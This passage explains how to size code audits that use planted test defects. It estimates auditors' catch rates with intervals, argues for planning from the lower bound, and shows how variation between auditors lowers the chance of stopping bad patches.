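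In crowdsourcing, where companies pay many people online to do small tasks, a common rule of thumb sets the number of test questions at the square root of the number of tasks each worker does. For 200 audits, that would be about 14 plants. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, derived the rule for workers who estimate quantities such as prices, where test questions show whether a worker tends to guess too high or too low. A few questions can reveal that bias, but a catch rate is harder to measure, and 14 plants would leave an interval of about 35% to 81%. Under both this rule and the formula for patches, the recommended percentage of tests varies with circumstances.

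The company can rarely save money by reusing planted defects, because reviewers may come to recognize them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns of the same problem in crowdsourcing, where workers notice and flag test questions that are repeated from a small pool.

Planting defects may make auditors more alert and so help them catch more real ones. The formulas leave out this effect because nobody yet knows how large it is for code.

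### Planning with the lower end of the interval

In the earlier example, auditors caught 24 of 40 planted defects, so the estimated catch rate was 60%, with an interval of about 45% to 74%. Suppose the company wants a 95% chance of stopping at least one of 10 bad patches among 1,000. This takes 431 audits at a catch rate of 60% and 575 at 45%.

If the company carries out 575 audits and the catch rate is really 60%, it has spent 36 hours more than necessary. If it carries out 431 and the catch rate is really 45%, its chance of stopping a bad patch is about 88%, and it doesn't know it has missed its target. For most companies, the wasted hours will be a smaller problem than unknowingly missing the target, which is a good reason to plan with 45%.

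*A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* (Green, 2025) discusses both ways of handling such uncertainty in animal disease surveys. One is to average over plausible detection rates, which usually increases the sample only modestly. The increase would be modest here too, since the 431 audits still give a chance of about 94.6% when averaged over the catch rates that fit 24 out of 40. The other is to plan for a bad case, for example by using a rate that the true detection rate has only a 5% chance of falling below. For 24 catches out of 40, that rate is about 47%, close to the lower end of the interval.

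The more cautious figure is better for a safety target, at least until more planted defects have narrowed the interval, because a single catch rate applies to every release that the same auditors review. If that rate is really 45%, the company will miss the target on all of them. The average is reasonable for a company that cares about its results over many unrelated decisions.

Catch rates can also vary between releases, for instance if a different auditor handles each one. Menzefricke extended acceptance sampling to inspectors whose error rates change between batches and showed how this affects the sample size. Suppose one auditor catches 90% of bad patches, another catches 30%, and each handles half of the releases. Their average catch rate is 60%, but the average chance that 431 audits stop at least one bad patch is only 87%, because the chance is just 75% for the weaker auditor's releases.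 Dividing every release between the two auditors would bring the chance back to about 95% with the same number of audits.
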